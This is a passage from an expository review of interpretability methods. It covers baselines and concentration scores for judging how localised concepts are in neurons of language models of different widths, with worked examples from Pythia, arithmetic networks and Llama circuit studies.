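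The probe may partly be detecting which question set an example came from, rather than whether the answer was wrong. The examples came from four question sets, and BioMistral's error rate ranged from 4.5% on one to 61% on another. By the paper's counts, a score that only identified the question set would have an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the probe. Many neurons probably carry information about the type of question. Probes trained and tested within one set had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.95, so the model's activations also contain information that predicts errors within a set.

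*NeuroActiSep*, the study of factual errors in general question answering, shows how the random draw affects the result. It compared the top-ranked neurons with sets drawn at random from all layers, using the same data that had been used to rank the neurons. Each set had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The random sets did slightly better in all three models, for example 0.753 against 0.738 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The top neurons may have done worse because they duplicated each other. The ranking still distinguished useful neurons from useless ones, since the lowest-ranked neurons scored only between 0.507 and 0.520.

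For small sets, by contrast, the study compared the selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers. This tests the choice of neurons within layers, whereas drawing from the whole model also tests the choice of layers.

The effect of width on a baseline of 500 random neurons depends on how many neurons carry the concept. If a single neuron carries it, the sample will include that neuron 24% of the time in a layer of 2,048 neurons but only 3% of the time in a layer of 16,384. If a fixed share of neurons carry it, the sample will include about as many of them at either width.

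### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, come close to an untrained baseline at several widths. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, in several versions:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
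- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that even the same word looks different each time.

A language model wrote an explanation of what activates each latent, then used that explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. In Pythia 70M, the random versions scored relatively badly, but in Pythia 6.9B their scores overlapped with those of the trained version, while the noise version scored near chance.

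This result doesn't necessarily mean that larger models learn less. The number of latents in each autoencoder was 64 times the dimension of the residual stream, so it rose from 32,768 for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger autoencoders are more specific and therefore easier to explain, even when the network is random. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The explanation score didn't reflect this difference because an explanation as simple as "fires on the word *river*" can still be accurate.

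The method of randomising a network also affects the baseline. The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained networks more closely than the networks from before training did, perhaps because redrawing preserves the size of the weights. Larger weights push more inputs into the curved part of the nonlinearity, so two untrained versions of a network can differ in how much they help a linear probe.

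In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their baselines froze the encoder's weights or the decoder's directions at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.69 on *SAEBench*'s sparse probing test, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. That gap is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found was needed to compare single runs conclusively at k = 1.

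The baseline with nearly fixed directions is less random than it sounds, because training could still align its latents considerably with real features. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but its similarity with a feature at right angles to that starting point can still be as high as 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

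### A baseline for each width

To compare how localised a concept is in Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B, a researcher could use untrained networks as follows:

1. Build several untrained networks at each width, with the same architecture as the trained model. Pythia's weights from before training provide one, and redrawing the weights provides more. Use the same method of randomising at both widths, and state whether the token vectors are random too.
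2. Run the same texts through every network and pool the activations in the same way.
3. Repeat the whole search on each network, as for a control task. Neuron 300 of an untrained network has no connection with neuron 300 of the trained one, so reusing the trained network's selection would amount to picking random neurons.
4. Repeat this for several values of k and several amounts of probe training data, since Zhang and Bowman's gains changed so much with the latter.
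5. Subtract the mean untrained score from the trained score, and report this gain with the standard deviation across the untrained networks.

For example, suppose five untrained networks at each width give these F1 scores for a 1-sparse probe:

| Width | Trained | Untrained, five seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.70, 0.73, 0.67, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
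| 16,384 | 0.92 | 0.78, 0.82, 0.75, 0.77, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

The larger model has the higher score but the smaller gain. The gains differ by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.015 (each standard deviation divided by √5, then combined), so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain the difference. However, this standard error covers only the untrained networks. With one trained model per width, the researcher cannot tell how much the trained scores would vary between training runs. A gain of 0.20 is also impossible if the baseline is already above 0.80, so it is worth reporting the error reduction relative to the untrained networks as well. This is 67% at the smaller width and 64% at the larger, so the two models look much more alike on this measure.

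Two seeds may be too few for an untrained baseline, and adding more takes little compute because the networks need no training. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by at most 0.1 points on layer 1 in most conditions, but by 1.1 points on CCG with 1% of the probe data.

### What a gain over an untrained network leaves open

Training changes all the weights, so when a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the gain could come from any part of the network. A probe on layer 10 may do better only because the trained token vectors group similar words together and the layers in between pass this on. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomising all other weights, as Heap and colleagues did in one version of their experiment, would help separate the effect of the token vectors from that of the later layers.

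A gain over an untrained network may also come from something that accompanies the concept, such as a neuron for politics in general when the concept is "politician". An untrained network would lack both kinds of neuron, so comparing against it doesn't show which kind the probe found. A gain also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the concept.

The absence of a gain is equally ambiguous. The comparison with ELMo's layer 2 suggests that two networks can reach the same accuracy for different reasons, one because it makes words easy to memorise and the other because it makes their grammatical category easy to read.

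A gain at k = 1 does not by itself show that training concentrated the concept in one neuron, because training may have made the concept more readable from the whole layer. Suppose training raises the F1 of the best neuron from 0.60 to 0.85. If the F1 of a probe on the full layer rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, the untrained layer already held nearly all of the readable information, and training mainly made it available from a single neuron. If the full-layer F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.97, the best neuron may have improved only because the concept became more readable across the layer.

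## Concentration scores for networks of different width

A sparse probe and its baselines produce a separate set of numbers for every k, and a concentration score reduces them to a single number. The mutual information gap is one of several such scores. When two layers differ in width, the choice of score can determine in which layer the concept seems more localised.

### How the scores work

Let xᵢ be the contribution of neuron i, which is never negative. It can be the neuron's mutual information with the concept, or the size of its weight in a linear probe. Dividing by the total gives the neuron's share, pᵢ = xᵢ / Σxⱼ. The main scores are:

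- The number of neurons needed, K, is the smallest k at which a k-sparse probe achieves a chosen part, such as 90%, of the full layer's improvement over the null score.
- The share of width is K/d.
- The participation ratio, or effective number of neurons, is 1 / Σpᵢ². It equals m if m neurons have equal shares and the rest have none.
- The entropy-based effective number is 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It also equals m for m equal shares.
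- The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 Σ pᵢ (d − i + ½) / d, with the neurons sorted from the smallest share to the largest.
- Hoyer's index is (√d − Σxᵢ / √Σxᵢ²) / (√d − 1).
- The area under the score-against-k curve is the average, over k from 1 to some limit, of the part of the full layer's improvement that k neurons achieve.

Economists devised the Gini coefficient to measure wealth inequality. It is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and close to 1 if one neuron contributes everything. Hoyer's index runs from 0 to 1 in the same way. For example, if four neurons have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the participation ratio is 1.9, the entropy-based number is 2.6, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 and Hoyer's index is 0.61. The entropy-based number is higher than the participation ratio because it gives more weight to small shares.

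For probe weights, the participation ratio usually uses the squared weights as contributions, so it equals (Σw²)² / Σw⁴. The Gini coefficient and Hoyer's index usually use the absolute weights. The examples below follow these conventions.

The meaning of a concentration score also depends on which vector is scored. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) applies Hoyer's index to a language model's hidden vectors and averages it over tokens and layers. This measures how few dimensions are strongly active on a text, but not how localised any particular concept is.

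The number of neurons needed depends on the chosen threshold. When Kantamneni and colleagues plotted probe performance against the number of autoencoder latents, k, the curves for most tasks rose smoothly and only some jumped at a particular k. Suppose one neuron achieves 85% of the full improvement in one network, and reaching 95% takes 20 neurons. In another network, one neuron achieves 40%, and reaching 95% takes five. The concept is more localised in the first network at a threshold of 80%, but in the second at a threshold of 95%.

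### Five neurons at two widths

Suppose that in a layer of Pythia 70M, five neurons carry a concept in equal shares and the other 2,043 carry nothing. In a layer of Pythia 6.9B, either five neurons again carry the concept, or each of the five has split into eight narrower ones, making 40. The narrower neurons might respond to past-tense verbs of motion, for example, or of speech. The table applies when a probe needs all of the neurons that carry the concept and each adds equally to the probe's score.

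| Score | 5 of 2,048 | 5 of 16,384 | 40 of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Share of width | 0.24% | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| Participation ratio | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Entropy-based number | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| Hoyer's index | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.958 |
| Area, first 50 neurons | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Area, whole layer | 0.9990 | 0.9999 | 0.9988 |

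If five neurons carry the concept in both models, the participation ratio is the same for both, but the Gini coefficient and Hoyer's index are higher for the larger model, indicating greater concentration. If each neuron instead splits into eight in the larger model, the participation ratio is eight times as high, indicating that the concept is more spread out, while the Gini coefficient is unchanged and Hoyer's index is somewhat lower.

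These disagreements follow from the formulas. For m equal shares, the Gini coefficient is 1 − m/d, which is 1 minus the share of width. Hoyer's index is 1 − (√m − 1)/(√d − 1), which falls between a count and a share of width. Five neurons in the narrow layer would therefore get the same score as 5 in the wide layer under the participation ratio, about 21 under Hoyer's index and 40 under the Gini coefficient.

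The area under the curve depends on how far the horizontal axis extends. It behaves like a neuron count if the curve stops at 50 neurons in both layers, and much like a share of the layer if the curve runs over the whole layer. In the second case, nearly every localised concept scores above 0.99.

A count of neurons is the better measure for a researcher who wants to inspect them or switch them off, since the work grows with their number. A share of the network's neurons is more useful for measuring how much of its capacity the concept takes up.

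### Copied neurons and silent neurons

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen scores against six criteria, most of which they took from economics. They wrote about lists of coefficients in signal processing, so applying their results to neurons is an extension. In terms of neurons, the criteria are:

- Robin Hood: moving some contribution from a larger neuron to a smaller one lowers the score, as long as the larger one stays larger.
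- Scaling: multiplying all contributions by the same number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every neuron lowers the score.
- Cloning: copying the entire set of neurons changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one neuron is large enough, making it still larger raises the score.
- Babies: adding neurons that contribute nothing raises the score.

Only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria. Hoyer's index fails only Cloning. The inverse of the participation ratio for weights, which also rises with concentration, fails Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies.

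The Robin Hood failure matters little, because it comes from squaring the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 1 and 2, and 0.01 is moved from the second to the first, giving 0.31, 0.99 and 2. The weights are now more even, but the participation ratio falls slightly, from 1.523 to 1.518. Moving part of a larger squared weight to a smaller one always raises the ratio.

Cloning and Babies matter more because they describe two extreme ways to widen a layer. One could go from 2,048 neurons to 16,384 by replacing each neuron with eight copies (Cloning) or by adding 14,336 silent neurons (Babies).

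| Score | Eight copies of every neuron | Silent neurons added |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons a probe needs | unchanged | unchanged |
| Share of width | one eighth | one eighth |
| Participation ratio | eight times as high | unchanged |
| Gini coefficient | unchanged | higher |
| Hoyer's index | slightly lower | higher |

The participation ratio is 40 whether each original neuron is replaced by eight exact copies or by eight narrower neurons. A sparse probe can distinguish the two cases because it needs only one copy of each original neuron, but all 40 of the narrower neurons.

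Hurley and Rickard admit that Cloning is "somewhat controversial". They argue for it on the grounds that measured sparsity should settle on a fixed value as more coefficients are drawn from the same distribution. This supports the Gini coefficient if a wider layer resembles a larger sample of the same kinds of neurons. If the larger network instead uses its extra neurons for other concepts, they do not respond to this concept, and the Gini coefficient would rise even though the concept's own neurons had not changed. Which score is fairer therefore depends partly on what the extra neurons do. For layers of equal width, Hoyer's index also meets the remaining criteria, as Hurley and Rickard note.

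### Information or probe weights

A neuron can have a large probe weight without carrying any information about the concept. In the earlier example of neurons with activations f + p and p, a probe detects French (f) with the weights (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, so the participation ratio is 2, although the second neuron alone does no better than guessing. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses an example of the same form to illustrate suppressors, inputs that help only by cancelling noise in other inputs. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), common methods for explaining machine-learning models also assign importance to suppressors.

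Brain researchers met the same problem when interpreting recordings from many sensors, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave guidelines on which methods allow such interpretation. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the training data, a remedy it credits to Haufe and colleagues. The result measures how strongly each input varies with the classifier's output. In the example, f and p are independent and each have a variance of 0.25, so the covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), so only the first neuron now has a nonzero value.

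The brain-recording study took this step because weights also depend on the scale of each input, and the same is true when the inputs are neuron activations. Dividing each activation by the neuron's standard deviation before training removes the effect of scale, but not the effect of suppressors.

The participation ratio also depends on how the probe's penalty treats identical neurons. If eight neurons are identical, a penalty on the squared weights divides the weight equally among them, giving a ratio of 8. A penalty on the absolute weights is the same however the neurons share the weight, so training can put it all on one neuron, giving a ratio of 1. For such reasons, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that selecting dimensions by how well they predict is more robust than selecting them by weight. The problem especially affects comparisons between widths, because a wider layer may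 contain more near-copies and its probe may need a different penalty.

Per-neuron mutual information avoids suppressors and does not depend on a penalty, although it counts every copy in full and misses synergy. Width still affects the concentration scores, because most estimates are slightly above zero even for unrelated neurons. With 10,000 examples sorted into 20 bins, an unrelated neuron gets about 0.0014 bits on average for a yes-or-no concept. Errors this small can make a concept seem far more distributed in a larger model. Suppose five neurons have 0.2 bits each and every other neuron has a spurious 0.001 bits. The participation ratio is then 46 in the narrow layer and about 1,400 in the wide one, instead of 5 in both. The Gini coefficient drops from above 0.99 in both layers to 0.33 in the narrow one and 0.06 in the wide one.

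Subtracting each neuron's average score under shuffled labels removes this floor, but chance variation around it remains. A stricter rule is to count a neuron only if its score on the real labels is higher than the best neuron's score in nearly all of the shuffled runs. A 5% false-positive rate per neuron would be too lenient, since about 819 unrelated neurons would pass in the wide layer and 102 in the narrow one.

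### What random weights score

Suppose a probe's weights have no real structure and are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Their average fourth power is three times the square of their average square, so the participation ratio is d/3. The Gini coefficient is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Hoyer's index is about 0.2, because the average absolute weight is 80% of the root-mean-square weight.

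The table also includes a mixed case, in which five neurons share half of the total squared weight equally and random weights on the other neurons make up the rest. A probe trained on too little data might produce weights like these.

| Score | Random, 2,048 | Random, 16,384 | Mixed, 2,048 | Mixed, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 683 | 5,461 | 20 | 20 |
| Entropy-based number | 987 | 7,898 | 140 | 397 |
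| Gini coefficient | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.445 | 0.426 |
| Hoyer's index | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.411 | 0.427 |

In the mixed case, the participation ratio overstates the number of important neurons by a factor of four at both widths. The entropy-based number nearly triples in the wider layer because it gives more weight to the many small values. The Gini coefficient barely differs from its value for random weights, although five neurons hold half of the squared weight. It meets all of Hurley and Rickard's criteria but is the worst of these scores at revealing those neurons. Hoyer's index reveals them more clearly, at about twice its value for random weights.

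The null score also depends on which quantity is used as the contribution. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97 and tracked how its embedding matrix concentrated on a few frequencies. The matrix's Gini coefficient and inverse participation ratio, both computed from spectral power, stayed low while the network memorised its training examples, then rose sharply as it began to solve new ones. Spectral power is already a squared quantity, so for a random normal matrix with N frequency components, the Gini coefficient of the power is about 0.5, and the participation ratio is about N/6 instead of N/3.

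Fixed thresholds therefore do not carry over from one use to another. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient to describe how unevenly an intervention's effect is distributed over subspaces of GPT-2's representation. In the paper, values above 0.6 count as good and values below 0.3 as no significant concentration. But the squares of normally distributed random weights have a Gini coefficient of 0.64, which would count as good. The coefficient also depends on whether the effect is measured per subspace or per dimension. Dividing each effect by the number of dimensions in its subspace lowered the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.22 in one of the paper's examples and from 0.33 to 0.05 in another.

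### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected score compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible. If S is the score, S₀ the null score at the same width and S_max the highest possible score, then

corrected score = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

This formula gives 0 at chance level and 1 at the maximum. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form. If the maximum is 1, the formula also equals the error-reduction ratio for control tasks. Applying the formula to concentration scores, with a separate null at each width, is a suggestion rather than an established method.

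Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a clear case for such a correction in Latin. Their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy on both fastText and BERT, but always choosing the most common value also gives 65%, so the corrected accuracy is close to zero. The normalised mutual information was also roughly zero.

A study of one network at different stages of training shows how to apply the correction to concentration scores. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) examined all 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each Python construct, such as the for loop, Wilam compared each neuron's mean activation at the construct with its mean activation where the same token has another role, for example inside a comment. Wilam then divided each difference by the neuron's ordinary spread so that neurons could be compared. The concentration score is the share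 of the total squared difference that belongs to the top 5% of neurons. The corrected scores below are calculated from Wilam's figures for the for loop, with the untrained network as the null.

| Training tokens (billions) | Share in top 5% of neurons | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.390 | 0 |
| 4.19 | 0.471 | 0.13 |
| 83.9 | 0.538 | 0.24 |
| 2,034 | 0.505 | 0.19 |

In the untrained network, 5% of the neurons account for 39% of the squared difference. Normally distributed random values would give 28%, and using that figure as the null would raise the final corrected score from 0.19 to 0.31. Formulas for random weights are therefore only a rough guide, and measured nulls are preferable.

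Wilam also guards against mistaking noise for concentration. It draws the test prompts twice to get two readings and uses the difference between them as a unit of noise. Wilam calls a construct concentrated only if its score exceeds the untrained value by more than three of these units and the cosine between the two readings exceeds the untrained cosine by at least 0.20. For the for loop, the cosine rose from 0.427 to 0.984.

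The top-5% score works for comparisons within one network but not between networks of different widths, because it would cover 102 neurons in a layer of Pythia 70M and 819 in a layer of Pythia 6.9B. It would also give the same score, 1, to a concept in five neurons and a concept in 40 neurons.

Correcting a score for chance does not settle whether it should measure the number of neurons or their share of the layer, and can even change one into the other. The participation ratio, N, falls as concentration rises, and is the same for five neurons whatever the width of the layer. Its corrected score is (N₀ − N)/(N₀ − 1), where N₀ = d/3 is the null for a layer of d neurons. This gives 0.994 for five of 2,048 neurons, 0.9993 for five of 16,384 and 0.993 for 40 of 16,384. The corrected score is nearly constant when the share stays the same, because the null grows with width.

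Correcting the probe's score at each k before counting neurons is safer. In the earlier example that compared 1-sparse probes with untrained networks, the corrected scores are 0.67 in the narrow layer and 0.64 in the wide one, although the wide layer has the higher raw score. Repeating this for each k gives a corrected curve that shows how many neurons are needed. The method fails for large k if the probe can memorise all the control labels, because S₀ is then 1 and the formula divides by zero.

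Instead of a corrected score, one can report the percentile of the real labels' score among the scores of control labellings. If b of R control labellings score at least as high as the real labels, the probability of scoring this high by chance is about (b + 1)/(R + 1). This estimate is at least 4.8% with 20 control labellings and at least 0.5% with 200.

A percentile shows whether a result beats chance, but it is a poor measure of by how much. For all 31 constructs that Wilam could test with scrambled labels, the real response was larger than the 95th percentile of the scrambled ones. The percentile alone would not distinguish between these constructs, although the margin ranged from 7 to 13 times the 95th percentile.

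### The fastText and BERT comparison

For a grammatical property, fastText needed about 10 of its 300 dimensions and BERT about 35 of its 768. The last two rows of the table treat the needed dimensions as if they had equal shares.

| Score | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions needed | 10 | 35 |
| Share of width | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Hoyer's index | 0.868 | 0.816 |

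All four scores show that fastText is more concentrated than BERT, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether we use counts or shares. If a better probe needed only 25 dimensions in BERT, the two shares would be about equal, but the count for BERT would still be two and a half times the count for fastText.

### What to report

There is no standard set of scores for comparing concentration across widths. The following combination is a proposal that draws on the work above:

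- The full layer's score and its null at each width. A concentration score describes how neurons share the information, however little there is, so it means nothing if the probe cannot read the concept.
- The chance-corrected score for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the whole search repeated on the control labels. The curve shows whether a conclusion depends on one threshold.
- The number of neurons needed at two thresholds, such as 80% and 95%, both as a count and as a share of width.
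- The participation ratio of the per-neuron information, after removing the floor. A high participation ratio with a small number of neurons needed suggests that many neurons carry copies of the same information.
- The variation of each score across control labellings and, where possible, across training runs.

The Gini coefficient and Hoyer's index are optional. When a few neurons contribute equally to a concept, the Gini coefficient gives the same information as the share of width, and Hoyer's index mixes count and share in a way that is hard to interpret. A paper that reports either measure should also give the width, the null score and whether the contributions are absolute or squared.

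A concept is more localised in the larger network if both the count and the share are lower there, and less localised if both are higher. Often the count rises while the share falls. For example, if a concept takes five neurons in Pythia 70M and 20 in Pythia 6.9B, it occupies four times as many neurons but half as large a share of the layer. A researcher should then report both changes instead of calling the concept more or less localised.

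## Findings on small and large models

In the main test of how localisation changes with model size, Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 concepts. On average, the larger models represented the concepts with fewer neurons, but several kinds of concept did not follow this trend. All seven models trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain the results.

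### Seven sizes of Pythia

For each concept, model and layer, the researchers used adaptive thresholding to shrink a probe step by step from 256 neurons to one, and measured its F1 score on held-out data. They kept the score of each model's best layer and averaged over similar concepts, such as the 16 parts of speech. They count a concept as sparser in one model than in another if its score drops less as the number of neurons, k, decreases.

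| Concepts | Change as the models grow |
|---|---|
| Programming languages | sparser |
| Facts about people, such as occupation | sparser, with dedicated neurons only in larger models |
| Parts of speech | hardly any change |
| Compound words | hardly any change |
| Plain-text features, such as capitalisation | some of the simplest are sparser in the smallest models |

Individual concepts varied more than these averages. As the models grew, some concepts gained a dedicated neuron, some lost one, and others changed from size to size without a clear pattern.

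These results compare counts of neurons. If a concept's neuron count hardly changes between Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B, its share of a layer in the larger model is about an eighth of its share in the smaller one.

### Late learning and neuron splitting

Gurnee and colleagues think that two processes produced this mixture. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one of them in a hypothesis called the quantization model of scaling. Under this hypothesis, networks learn features in order of how much they improve predictions, and larger networks learn more of them. Parts of speech matter in every sentence, so even Pythia 70M would have learned them, and making the model larger would change little. Whether a particular person is a singer or a politician matters in far fewer texts, so only larger models would devote neurons to it.

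The other process is neuron splitting, which makes a concept less localised in a larger model. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters. A larger one might instead have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

Splitting has a large effect on probes with few neurons. Suppose one perfect neuron splits into eight narrower ones that fire equally often and never together. A probe on one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/8, so its F1 falls from 1 to 0.22. F1 is 0.67 with four of the neurons and 1 with all eight.

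When a model learns a concept late, scores rise at k = 1 and usually for the full layer as well. When a neuron splits, the score at k = 1 falls but the full-layer score does not. An average over many concepts can hide both effects, since some parts of speech could become sparser while others split. As a more direct test, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that future work train a sparse probe to predict the activation of a coarse neuron from the sum of a few finer ones.

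Some evidence for splitting comes from vision. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes retraining an improved version of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. The small versions had neurons that covered many kinds of car, and the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the evidence here is his observations of the neurons rather than a probe score with a baseline.

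If neurons do split in this way, whether larger networks are more localised depends on the labels. A probe for "car" would need more neurons in the larger network, while a probe for "sports car" might need fewer. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a dataset made for one model size may not suit another.

### How much the search contributed

Gurnee and colleagues did not run control tasks or untrained networks at each size, and their baseline of random projections involves no search, so we can only estimate how much of the trend comes from larger models having more layers and neurons to choose from. The last column of this table applies the earlier calculation to all seven models, showing how many percentage points the best layer gains by chance.

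| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Share kept by the filter | Gain from choosing the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 50% | 0.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 33% | 1.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 25% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 6.25% | 1.4 |

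Choosing the best layer favours the largest model over the smallest by only about half a point. On its own, this effect would also produce a small dip at Pythia 1B, which has fewer layers than Pythia 410M, so a steady rise through those sizes would need another explanation.

Having more neurons to choose from has a similarly small effect on the results for facts about people. No name occurs more than three times in any of these datasets, so 6,000 examples contain at least 2,000 different names. If a coin toss decided the label of each of 2,000 names, and each neuron fired for a random half of them, the best neuron in Pythia 70M would match about 54.6% of the labels and the best in Pythia 6.9B about 55.5%. The larger number of neurons therefore adds about one percentage point, which is too little to turn a concept that no single neuron detects into one that a single neuron detects well.

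Both effects favour the larger models. The smallest models still did better on plain-text features, which makes that result more convincing. For parts of speech and compound words, the same effects could hide a slight loss of sparsity in the larger models.

The effect of the 1,024-neuron filter is harder to assess. In wider layers, it kept more neurons that matched a concept by chance, which raises the larger models' scores. But it also discarded more neurons that are useful only in combination, which lowers those scores, especially at larger k. The probes' settings may also suit some widths better than others, because the researchers tuned them on a small subset of concepts and models and reused them for the rest.

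Even a perfect correction for the search would not isolate the effect of width, because the larger Pythia models mostly also have more layers and a wider residual stream, and they make better predictions. The study also used only one trained model per size, so it cannot show how much a concept's sparsity varies between training runs.

### Networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers have worked out much of the computation in very small networks trained on mathematical problems, so they know which concepts to look for. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that adds two numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

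The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency w = 2πf/113, where f is a whole number, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Adding 113 to a or b turns the angle through a whole number of circles, so the network doesn't have to compute the remainder in a separate step. The network used five frequencies. For about 85% of its neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

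Most of these neurons represent a single frequency, so in one sense they are very clean. But if they are divided equally among the five frequencies, each frequency occupies about 87 neurons, or 17% of the layer, which Gurnee and colleagues would call a fairly dense representation.

A probe would need more than one neuron but fewer than 87. An idealised neuron has the activation ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)), where the phase φ differs between neurons. The best single neuron of this kind explains 11% of the variance of cos(w(a + b)). Four neurons with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees together explain 80%, because the parts that depend on a and b separately cancel out. Reading sin(w(a + b)) takes another four neurons, with phases halfway between these.

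Nanda and colleagues also used a concentration score, the Gini coefficient, but applied it to the frequencies in the network's weights. The score rose as the network discarded what it had memorised and came to rely on a few frequencies. It measures how few frequencies the network uses, not how many neurons carry each one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to group operations, such as applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. These networks use representations, which are ways of writing each operation as a matrix, instead of frequencies. Networks trained on the same problem from different random starting points learned different sets of representations. If only one network is trained at each of two widths, a difference caused by the starting points could therefore be mistaken for an effect of width.

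No published study seems to apply one measure of localisation to both arithmetic networks and language models, and doing so would be difficult for several reasons. An arithmetic network has only a few concepts to probe, in this case five frequencies, whereas Gurnee and colleagues could average over more than 100. It also has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher can test a probe on all of them, which removes sampling error, but every number in the test set will also have appeared in the probe's training set.

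Control tasks are also a problem because there are no word types to label. One could give each of the 113 possible sums a random binary label, but the network was trained to tell these sums apart. A probe that did well on the random labels would be using the network's main computation, so its score would be a poor estimate of what the probe does by itself. The null score is also high with only 113 labels. If each of 512 neurons fired for a random half of the sums, the best neuron would match about 65% of the labels.

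Most probing studies use yes-or-no concepts, but the concepts in these networks are periodic. The label "the sum is below 57" mainly follows a wave with a period of 113, so a linear probe could hardly detect it if the network used only much higher frequencies. A fairer label would be whether cos(w(a + b)) is positive, where w is one of the network's own frequencies. Alternatively, a researcher could predict the cosine itself and report R² instead of F1, but language-model concepts would then need continuous labels too.

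### Whether neurons are good units in language models

Comparing networks by neuron counts is worthwhile only if neurons are also meaningful units in large models. Several 2026 studies address this, mostly by examining what neurons do within one model at a time.

In their study of singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, sets of neurons that are enough to produce a behaviour, in this case choosing whether "the secretaries near the cars" continues with "have" or "has". They worked as follows:

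1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Estimate how much each neuron's change in activation between the two sentences affects the model's preference for one verb form.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest effects, and fix all others at their average activation.
4. On 40 new pairs, measure how much of the preference survives. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 when every neuron is fixed and 3.8 with the circuit, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95.

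About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 (about 0.04% of the model's 458,752) gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the researchers count a neuron separately at each token.

The size of the circuit depended on the method used to estimate the effects in step 2. With Integrated Gradients, which averages over ten intermediate points between the two sentences, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. This difference disappeared with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. It therefore came partly from the search method, as can happen with sparse probes.

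This comparison keeps the model fixed, so it needs no control for model size, but the number of units still differs by type. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, 4,096 output dimensions and 32,768 autoencoder latents. If units were counted as a share of all units of the same type in the layer, the hundredfold advantage of neurons over output dimensions would be about 350-fold.

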